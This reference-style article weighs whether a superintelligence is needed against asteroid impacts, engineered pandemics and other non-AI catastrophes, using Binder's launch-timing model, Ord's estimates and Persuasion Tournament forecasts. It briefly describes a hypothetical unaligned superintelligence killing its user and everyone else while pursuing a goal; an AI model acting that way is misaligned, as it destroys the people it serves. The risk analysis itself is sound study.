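# Is a superintelligence needed to prevent asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and other non-AI catastrophes?

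## The claim, and what "needed" means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science and strategy. Some writers on the long-term future argue that one that did what its makers wanted could protect humanity from non-AI catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics. Some of them treat this as a reason to build one, and a few as a reason to build one soon. The obvious reply is that these catastrophes are rare, that telescopes and vaccines can deal with many of them, and that a superintelligence might be more dangerous than anything it guarded against.

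People on both sides use "needed" loosely, which causes a fair amount of the disagreement. A few other terms need to be defined first.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet it because it could only play chess. The scientific community has done things no single person could, but it does not meet the definition either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Deep Blue is an example of narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task and without general agency. A program that picks out asteroids in telescope images is also narrow AI, and making one does not require building a superintelligence.

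An aligned AI is one whose aims and conduct are what its makers and humanity would want. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how an unaligned superintelligence might behave when given a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Every claim about protection from asteroids or plagues concerns an aligned superintelligence, because an unaligned one might deflect asteroids for its own reasons and could still kill people itself.

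The same 2002 paper is the source of the usual idea of an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A comet large enough to destroy the species would cause one. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. A pandemic that killed one person in five would be a global catastrophe. According to Bostrom, so would the worst plagues of the past if they had struck everywhere at once. The distinction matters because smaller disasters happen more often than larger ones, and because a defence that doesn't save everybody may still save enough people to rebuild.

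The yearly hazard of a catastrophe is the chance that it happens in a given year. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is close to *h* times *T* while that product is small. For example, a hypothetical hazard of 1 in 10,000 gives a chance of about 0.3% over thirty years, 1% over a century and 63% over ten thousand years. A danger that is minor for one generation can therefore be likely to end a civilisation that never does anything about it.

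Much of this debate also depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk adds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroid impact is the standard example. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, points out that unless somebody deflects asteroids, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step risk comes once, with a transition, and generally does not grow with the time the transition takes. The creation of the first superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of risk transition risk, as *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* notes. Every year of waiting adds to a state risk, whereas waiting may lower a step risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

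The EA Forum entry adds that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones step risks, but there are large exceptions. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet their danger accumulates every year that the missiles stand ready. The risk of an engineered pandemic, one caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or built, seems similar, because once the technique exists, someone may misuse it in any year. Most of the danger that could justify haste therefore probably comes from people, and comparing AI only with natural risks would leave it out.

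### From 2003 to 2026

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it eventually and humanity will have to face its risks. But a superintelligence could also reduce or eliminate other existential risks. His example was advanced nanotechnology, in particular its use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may escape the risk from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

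Neither asteroids nor engineered pandemics appear by name in that argument, and they would not have been the best examples. A year earlier Bostrom had called species-destroying impacts extremely rare, and impacts were not in the top seven of his tentative ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth.

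The weak point in the 2003 argument is its treatment of the AI risk itself. Bostrom reasons as though that risk were the same size whenever humanity builds superintelligence. If so, building it early is plainly right, since waiting only adds other dangers. But "with great care" and "as soon as possible" conflict. If care takes time, and that time reduces the AI risk, then the conclusion requires some estimate of how fast the risk falls and how large the other dangers are, which the paper does not give.

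Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which seems to be where the state/step distinction originated, shifted the emphasis away from "as soon as possible". According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on the book, he judged the state risks of remaining in the present, pre-AI condition to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that explains why no alien civilisation has visibly spread through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, the background dangers may be worse than they look. But this evidence is indirect, because even if the argument is right, it does not show which danger is the filter or whether a superintelligence would stop it.

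Later writers have mostly stated the claim as a conditional. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that delaying AI gives people longer to work on alignment but may increase other risks, especially from synthetic biology and nanotechnology as those fields mature. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. In an interview excerpted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom says he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours moving fairly fast, mainly because people alive today are dying of age and disease, but it also lists defence against new bioweapons among the benefits.

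### Helping, being needed, being worth the hurry

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the remark that it is hard to think of any problem a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve" stands only two paragraphs from the advice to build one as soon as possible. Between the two lie three separate claims, which people often run together:

- **A superintelligence would help.** With an aligned superintelligence, the chance of the catastrophe would be lower than without one.
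- **It is needed.** Nothing else would bring that chance down far enough in time.
- **It is worth hurrying for.** The danger that humanity avoids by having a superintelligence sooner is greater than the danger it adds by building one in haste.

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will strike the Earth in forty years. A superintelligence would surely help. It could calculate the orbit more precisely, design a better spacecraft and perhaps get governments to agree on who pays. But forty years leaves time for several attempts with ordinary spacecraft. If a modest early push is enough to make the asteroid miss, humanity does not need a superintelligence to survive, and has even less reason to rush to build one.

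The third claim can also fail when the second holds, because rushing to build a superintelligence that is needed can still add far more risk than it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, that people can do nothing about it, and that a superintelligence would prevent it entirely. A superintelligence would then be needed, and having it ten years earlier would spare humanity a risk of about 1 in 100,000. But if the rush raised the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by one percentage point, it would add a thousand times as much risk as it removed.

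Such a comparison should count only the removable hazard, which is the part of the yearly hazard that remains after the best other defences and that a superintelligence would remove. Vaccines, treaties, spacecraft and narrow AI remove some of the hazard first, and a superintelligence may be unable to remove some of the rest. Counting the entire risk of a pandemic as a benefit of superintelligence therefore overstates the benefit.

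"Needed" is also ambiguous about time. Over a million years humanity will certainly need some defence against large asteroids, and perhaps a superintelligence is the best one. That is an argument against never building one, a position fewer people hold than one might think. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They are about as pessimistic as anyone on the subject, but they would still consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to creating them now. People actually face a choice about delay, so the relevant period is the length of that delay, which might be ten years or fifty.

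Whether a superintelligence is needed also depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. A useful test is whether other defences can make that risk small compared with the risk of building a superintelligence in the same period. Requiring them to reduce the risk to zero is less useful, because a superintelligence would then count as needed against every catastrophe, and so would any other measure that helps a little.

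### The view that early warning is enough

The opposing view is that non-AI catastrophes are rare over a few decades, and that early warning and ordinary defences can handle those that occur. Nobody seems to have published a full statement of this view. The campaigners and commentators who opposed a rush to superintelligence in 2025 and 2026 did so on other grounds.

Several writers say that people can get the benefits by safer means. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medical research. Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* addresses the objection that dealing with climate change or cancer requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains. He replies that advanced narrow AI may do much of that work, and he compares using AGI to fighting a house fire with an experimental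 extinguisher that might level the city. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* likewise proposes, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, that people prevent the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence and build many other kinds of AI. These proposals resemble the early-warning view. But people can work on medicine and climate change for years and learn as they go, so an argument about those problems does not necessarily apply to a disaster that happens only once.

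Others argue from the danger of AI alone. The protest group Stop AI holds that no experiment could show a superintelligence to be safe forever, so nobody should build one, whatever it might do for cancer or the climate. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's 2026 paper chiefly because Bostrom is willing to gamble with everyone's lives without asking them. On premises like these, the frequency of asteroid impacts hardly matters. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, covers China and the motives of AI companies but has no entry on whether a pause would leave humanity exposed to other catastrophes. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats but argue that superintelligence is more pressing, partly because investors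 are not spending tens of billions of dollars on making superviruses. This argument concerns relative urgency and leaves open how well anybody could cope with a supervirus.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) raises a different doubt. It finds too little reason to believe that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify taking substantial risks now. This bears on whether a superintelligence would arrive in time to help, though judgements of how close anyone is to building one quickly go out of date.

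The early-warning view has to be put together from several arguments, and its best version relies on more than the rarity of these catastrophes. First, only the risk during the delay counts, and a natural event that happens once in a million years is unlikely to happen in a few decades. Second, warning turns some catastrophes into engineering problems. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's position decades ahead, and an outbreak starts with a few patients before it reaches millions. Third, to prevent an existential catastrophe, defences only have to keep enough people alive and organised for civilisation to recover. Finally, if a warning came of something ordinary means could not stop, humanity could still decide to build a superintelligence, with a much better reason for taking the risk.

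That last consideration holds only if the warning is longer than the time it takes to build a superintelligence safely. It might be for a large asteroid, but it almost certainly is not for an engineered pandemic, where the view is weakest. Unlike a natural outbreak, an engineered one involves an attacker who has a reason to evade doctors. The "doomsday virus" that Bostrom described in 2002 combines high mortality with long latency, so people would spread it well before anyone fell ill, and a surveillance system that relies on sick patients would detect it late. The absence of past catastrophes is also weak evidence about a hazard that depends on new techniques, and in his 2026 paper Bostrom expects the background risk to increase as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. The early-warning view therefore looks considerably stronger for asteroids than for engineered pandemics, so a single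 verdict on "non-AI catastrophes" would be misleading.

Anyone who wants to judge the claim has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, since each answer feeds into the next:

1. Which catastrophes count, existential ones only or global ones too, and over how many years of delay?
2. What is the yearly hazard of each, and is it steady or rising?
3. How much of that hazard can warning, ordinary defences and narrow AI remove within the same years?
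4. How much of the remainder would an aligned superintelligence remove, and how soon after its arrival?
5. How likely is it that building a superintelligence ends in an existential catastrophe, and how far does that chance fall with each year of further work on safety?
6. Do only the people alive today count in the balance, or all those who might live later as well?

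## Comparing the risk of waiting with the risk of building

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) uses a few lines of calculus to model the trade-off between waiting and building early. The model is crude, but it shows which numbers matter: the yearly hazard of waiting, the present risk from AI, and how fast safety work reduces that risk. The best-known estimates of the yearly hazard differ by a factor of ten or more.

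### The best moment to launch

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity is still alive in year *t* if nobody has built a superintelligence, and let *d* be the yearly hazard of extinction. Each year takes away a fraction *d* of whatever chance is left, so

*S*′ = −*dS*

and, if *d* is constant, *S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*dt*). Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a superintelligence built in year *t* is aligned. Binder assumes that an aligned one lets humanity achieve its full potential and that an unaligned one kills everybody. The only goal is to make the good ending as likely as possible. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and the launch then has to go well, so the overall chance of success is

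*P*(*t*) = *S*(*t*)*p*(*t*).

To find the best *t*, differentiate with the product rule and substitute −*dS* for *S*′:

*P*′ = *Sp*′ + *S*′*p* = *S*(*p*′ − *dp*).

Since *S* is positive, the sign depends on the bracket. Waiting helps as long as *p*′/*p* is greater than *d* and hurts once it is smaller, so the best moment comes when

*p*′/*p* = *d*.

People should wait as long as the proportional yearly growth in the chance of alignment, *p*′/*p*, exceeds the yearly hazard. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, *p*′/*p* is at least as large as *p*′, so waiting is right whenever *p*′ alone exceeds the hazard, even if *p* is unknown. For example, if another year of work would add half a percentage point to the chance of alignment, and the yearly hazard is a tenth of a percentage point, people should wait another year however safe or dangerous AI is at that point.

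To get a number, Binder assumes that the AI risk *r* = 1 − *p* falls exponentially at a rate *k*. Then *p*′ = *kr*, and the condition becomes *kr*/(1 − *r*) = *d*, which rearranges to

*r* = *d*/(*k* + *d*).

With *k* at 10% a year and *d* at 0.1% a year, this gives 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. People should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, then launch.

If the risk starts at 10%, it takes 23 years to reach the threshold. An immediate launch has a 90% chance of success, compared with 96.7% after 23 years and 95.1% after fifty years. The chance of success changes fairly little near its peak. Launching ten years too early lowers it by about 0.7 percentage points, and launching ten years too late lowers it by about half that.

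In the model, waiting forever is never the best choice, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone and at some point even a bad gamble is better than none. Binder derives a limit on the wait. However safe the technology becomes, a launch in year *t* has at most an *S*(*t*) probability of success, whereas a launch today succeeds with probability *p*(0). Waiting until *S*(*t*) is below *p*(0) is therefore a mistake, and *S*(*t*) falls to that level after ln(1/*p*(0))/*d* years. If *p*(0) is 90% and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the limit is 105 years. If the hazard is one in a million a year, the limit is about 105,000 years, so there is almost no reason to hurry.

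Binder adds that most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that their yearly risk of being destroyed is higher than humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique reduced the risk from 15% to 8%, that government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

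### The removable hazard

Binder's aligned superintelligence ends all danger, which is generous. The following extension is this reference's own and drops that assumption. Suppose that a yearly hazard *d*₁ remains even after an aligned launch. Over an infinite future any constant *d*₁ would make extinction certain whatever people did, so the comparison needs a fixed horizon *T*, for example a century. The chance of surviving to *T* after a launch in year *t* is

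*e*^(−*dt*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*d*₁(*T* − *t*)) = *e*^(−*d*₁*T*) × *e*^(−(*d* − *d*₁)*t*) × *p*(*t*).

The factor *e*^(−*d*₁*T*) does not depend on the launch date. The remaining expression has the same form as Binder's formula, with the removable hazard, *d* − *d*₁, in place of *d*. The threshold therefore becomes *r* = (*d* − *d*₁)/(*k* + *d* − *d*₁).

Better ordinary defences shrink the removable hazard when they reduce a danger that a superintelligence would otherwise have reduced. If they only reduce a danger that a superintelligence could not affect, *d* and *d*₁ fall by the same amount and the best launch date doesn't change. If *d* = 0.1% and *d*₁ = 0.02%, the removable hazard is 0.08% a year and the threshold is about 0.8%. If vaccines, treaties and telescopes then eliminate three quarters of the removable hazard, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and reaching it takes another fourteen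 years of safety work at *k* = 10%. Cutting the removable hazard tenfold instead would add about 23 years. If *d*₁ were higher than *d*, because a world with superintelligence had more dangerous weapons in it, protection from catastrophes would give no reason to launch.

### What the model leaves out

Binder's model assumes that humanity chooses a single launch date. In practice, several companies and governments decide separately and deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems, and they may learn something from the earlier ones before deploying the dangerous one. The model also assumes that an attempt to build a superintelligence succeeds. Binder defends this by arguing that if a failed attempt would leave humanity little worse off, the possibility of failure does not change whether trying is better than doing nothing. That seems right, but the possibility of failure would matter if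 the attempt itself did damage, for instance by starting an arms race.

The model also has no partial outcomes. It excludes an AI disaster that kills a third of humanity, an aligned superintelligence that produces a mediocre future, and a future worse than extinction. Non-AI catastrophes count only if they kill everyone.

The most serious simplification is probably the assumption that the hazard does not depend on AI progress. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), points out that language models may make it easier for people with few skills to engineer a pathogen. In that case the years of waiting are more dangerous if AI companies spend them releasing ever stronger systems than if they pause. AI also helps with defence, so its net effect on the hazard is not obvious. The rule *p*′/*p* = *d* still holds for a hazard that changes over time, provided *d* means the hazard in the year of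 the decision. McAleese's 2022 comparison of AI risk with the sum of the other risks also allows for some of them to grow. But if the same research changes both *d* and *p*, nobody can choose one while holding the other fixed. The rate *k* also depends on what people do during the wait, because safety improves only if they work on it.

### Where hazard figures come from

Estimates of *d* usually combine counts from records, physical models and people's judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, offers good examples because participants wrote down how they reached many of their numbers.

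Estimating risk by counting past events works best when there have been several, but even then it takes a good deal of judgement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams, 2023) reports that teams in the tournament most often put the historical rate of natural epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that extrapolating this rate would imply a chance of about 20–24% by 2100. Most forecasters gave a much lower figure, reasoning that earlier centuries had no antibiotics, vaccines or disease surveillance. They also disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust the death tolls.

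A record with no events in it gives much less information about the risk. At the time of the tournament, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. Some participants applied the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have not happened yet. If the yearly hazard is *h*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*. For 77 years that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year. A hazard that high would make such a war almost certain by 2100, yet the record does not firmly exclude it and is also consistent with a hazard close to zero. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that other participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events, or tried to estimate the chance that each Cold War near miss could have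 ended in war. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on small disasters are mostly an unreliable guide to disasters large enough to cause extinction. Natural hazards are the main exception, because humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on how likely they are to cause extinction.

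Physical models can cover events that nobody has seen, and they have done so fairly successfully for climate change. Ord splits the problem into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that will cause and how much damage the warming will do. When he wrote his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the UN's climate panel gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which left about a one-in-six chance of more. Research has since narrowed the panel's range to 2.5 to 4°C, with 95% confidence that the figure is below 5°C. The damage estimate remains weak, because physics alone cannot predict whether a civilisation recovers.

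Physical models don't always settle disagreements about risk. One example is nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. The models' results depend on the number of warheads, their targets and the season. Nobody has tested the models, and it is unclear how well volcanic eruptions approximate the effects of burning cities. Some XPT participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few suspected that the modellers wrote with arms control in mind.

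For engineered pathogens and inventions nobody has made yet, there is neither a useful count nor a complete model. What remains is asking people.

### Ord's estimates

The most cited figures are from *The Precipice*, where Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
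|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
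| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

Excluding AI, these figures add up to about 9% for the century, or a little under 0.1% a year, which is close to the hazard in Binder's worked example. Asteroids and comets contribute roughly one part in ninety thousand of that total. Nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics and two catch-all rows, one for dangers that nobody has identified and an "other" row that includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. It is hard to say how much of any of these risks a superintelligence would remove, or what an ordinary defence against an unforeseen danger would look like.

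Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) finds that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic. This seems fair, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can produce an error of roughly that size. Aird also notes that the book leaves unclear what "unaligned AI" includes. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or also obedient systems controlled by a tyrant. Only the first kind clearly poses the risk that *r* stands for in the model.

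Ord revisited his 2020 estimates in February 2024 but did not publish new ones. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen after the invasion of Ukraine and the decay of arms control, and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. In his view, none of the risks had changed much relative to the rounding in his estimates.

Ord's estimates already allow for the efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow. Someone who puts his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics into the formula and then subtracts the effect of better vaccines may be counting that effect twice.

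### The Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tried to improve on one person's estimates by having many people argue about the risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and the experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

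Participants first made individual forecasts and wrote out their reasons. They then joined teams, which discussed the questions and wrote up the strongest arguments on each side. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, since forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction after it happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments work poorly for such questions because feedback comes so slowly. For questions about the years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' forecasts and earn more the closer their predictions are.

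In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
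| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in each row specialize in that row's risk. They were more worried than the superforecasters about everything except catastrophes from natural pathogens, where the two groups nearly agreed. Their estimates for nuclear weapons differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by more than seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war. The gap was widest, at a hundredfold, for extinction from engineered pathogens, which is unfortunate because the case for needing a superintelligence also looks strongest there.

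That row also has the weakest support. The organisers feared that open discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions only in short surveys before and after the tournament and did not request written reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven the second, so the 1% is the median of seven answers. Most of the fourteen were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues convincingly that nobody should base their views on this sample to any significant degree.

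The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Williams reports that their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. They may have expected the danger to come later or from an AI that releases a pathogen itself, or they may not have considered the two answers together. The superforecasters' answers show a smaller discrepancy. Their extinction figures for the separate hazards add up to about 0.5%, half of what they gave for extinction from any cause.

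### Why the groups disagreed

Participants in the tournament argued for four months, with money on offer, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war too, which suggests that the forecasts partly reflected temperament.

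Selection probably contributed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement calculated that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have lacked the relevant expertise. Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also thought that 59 questions were too many for the discussion to reach the real disagreements.

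People find it hard to state very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* found that about 3% to 6% of the answers to the extinction questions were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. A probability of zero implies that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which presumably few of them meant.

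*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that forecasts of extinction from AI are useless to governments. This objection has some merit, but it doesn't favour either side here, because the figures for engineered pandemics come from the same people using the same methods. Anyone who rejects the estimate of *r* on these grounds also has to reject most of *d*, and then has little basis for claiming that the other dangers are large enough to require a superintelligence.

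The model does offer a partial way round the problem. When *r* is small, the condition for waiting is roughly that *k* exceeds *d*/*r*. If a pessimist's numbers are all ten times too high, the errors cancel, and the advice on whether to wait another year barely changes. So it is worth comparing ratios. For nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events together, the extinction figures add up to about 0.09% for the superforecasters and 1.6% for the experts. Ord's estimates for the same hazards come to about 3.5%, although he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader. The highest total is nearly forty times the lowest. But the AI risk is about four times the total for the superforecasters, twice for the experts and three times for Ord. All of them think AI more dangerous than these other hazards combined, and by fairly similar margins. (With Ord's two catch-all rows included,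 his margin almost vanishes.)

Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters estimate that it is about five times as dangerous. This contradicts part of a claim by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks.

Neither set of forecasts quite matches the quantities in the model. The model's *r* is the risk if somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas the table gives the risk from AI whether or not anybody does. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 0.225% from AI, and of 1% from any cause when told to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%. The model's *d* is the hazard while the world waits, but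 the forecasts average over futures that include ones where a superintelligence arrives and either ends a pandemic or causes one.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. On three standard tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

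Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but no more accurate than two trivial algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some reason to prefer the medians in the table to any one participant's forecast.

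The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), found the same error on a subject closer to pandemics. Experts and superforecasters predicted that certain AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons would not appear before 2030, but some of them already existed.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but so far the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks have all been close to zero. Participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's answers, did give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. But that was only five people, and superforecasters may have scored well largely because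 they know one another and had a good idea of what the others would say.

This does not narrow the hundredfold disagreement about engineered pathogens. If they were the only hazard a superintelligence could remove, and *k* were 10%, that disagreement would shift the best launch date by about 46 years.

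## How often nature threatens human survival

Humanity has survived volcanoes, plagues and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred, as Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Simple algebra can turn this survival record into a numerical estimate of the risk, which also covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

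### What 200,000 years of survival implies

If the yearly risk of extinction is small and constant at *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is almost exactly *e*^(−*hT*). The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so this calculation uses 200,000 years for *T*. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 100,000 the chance was 14%, and at 1 in a million it was 82%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against a high yearly risk, but it doesn't show how low the risk is.

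Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, run this calculation backwards. They take as a baseline a negligible hazard of 1 in 100 million a year, under which survival to the present is almost certain, and ask which hazards would make the record much less likely than that. If *L* is the relative likelihood, then *e*^(−*hT*) = *L*, and so

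*h* = ln(1/*L*)/*T*.

For *L* = 1/10, this gives 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. For *L* = 1 in a million, it gives 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. These results give modest confidence that the true hazard is below the first figure and near certainty that it is below the second. A longer survival record would lower both limits.

| Starting point of the record | Years survived | Ceiling, modest confidence | Ceiling, near certainty |
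|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Someone who starts out treating every value of *h* as equally plausible should end up 90% sure that the hazard is below 1 in 87,000. For that person, a relative likelihood of one tenth at the ceiling equals a 10% probability that the hazard is above it. The two can differ for someone with other starting beliefs.

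Over the periods that matter for a decision about delay, three of these ceilings give the following chances of natural extinction.

| Yearly ceiling | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 870 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These are upper limits, and the true chances could be far lower. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks over a century is just below the lowest limit. Even the highest limit gives little reason to hurry. If safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, that limit would justify launching a superintelligence under Binder's formula only once the AI risk had fallen to about 0.07%, and only if the superintelligence removed every natural danger.

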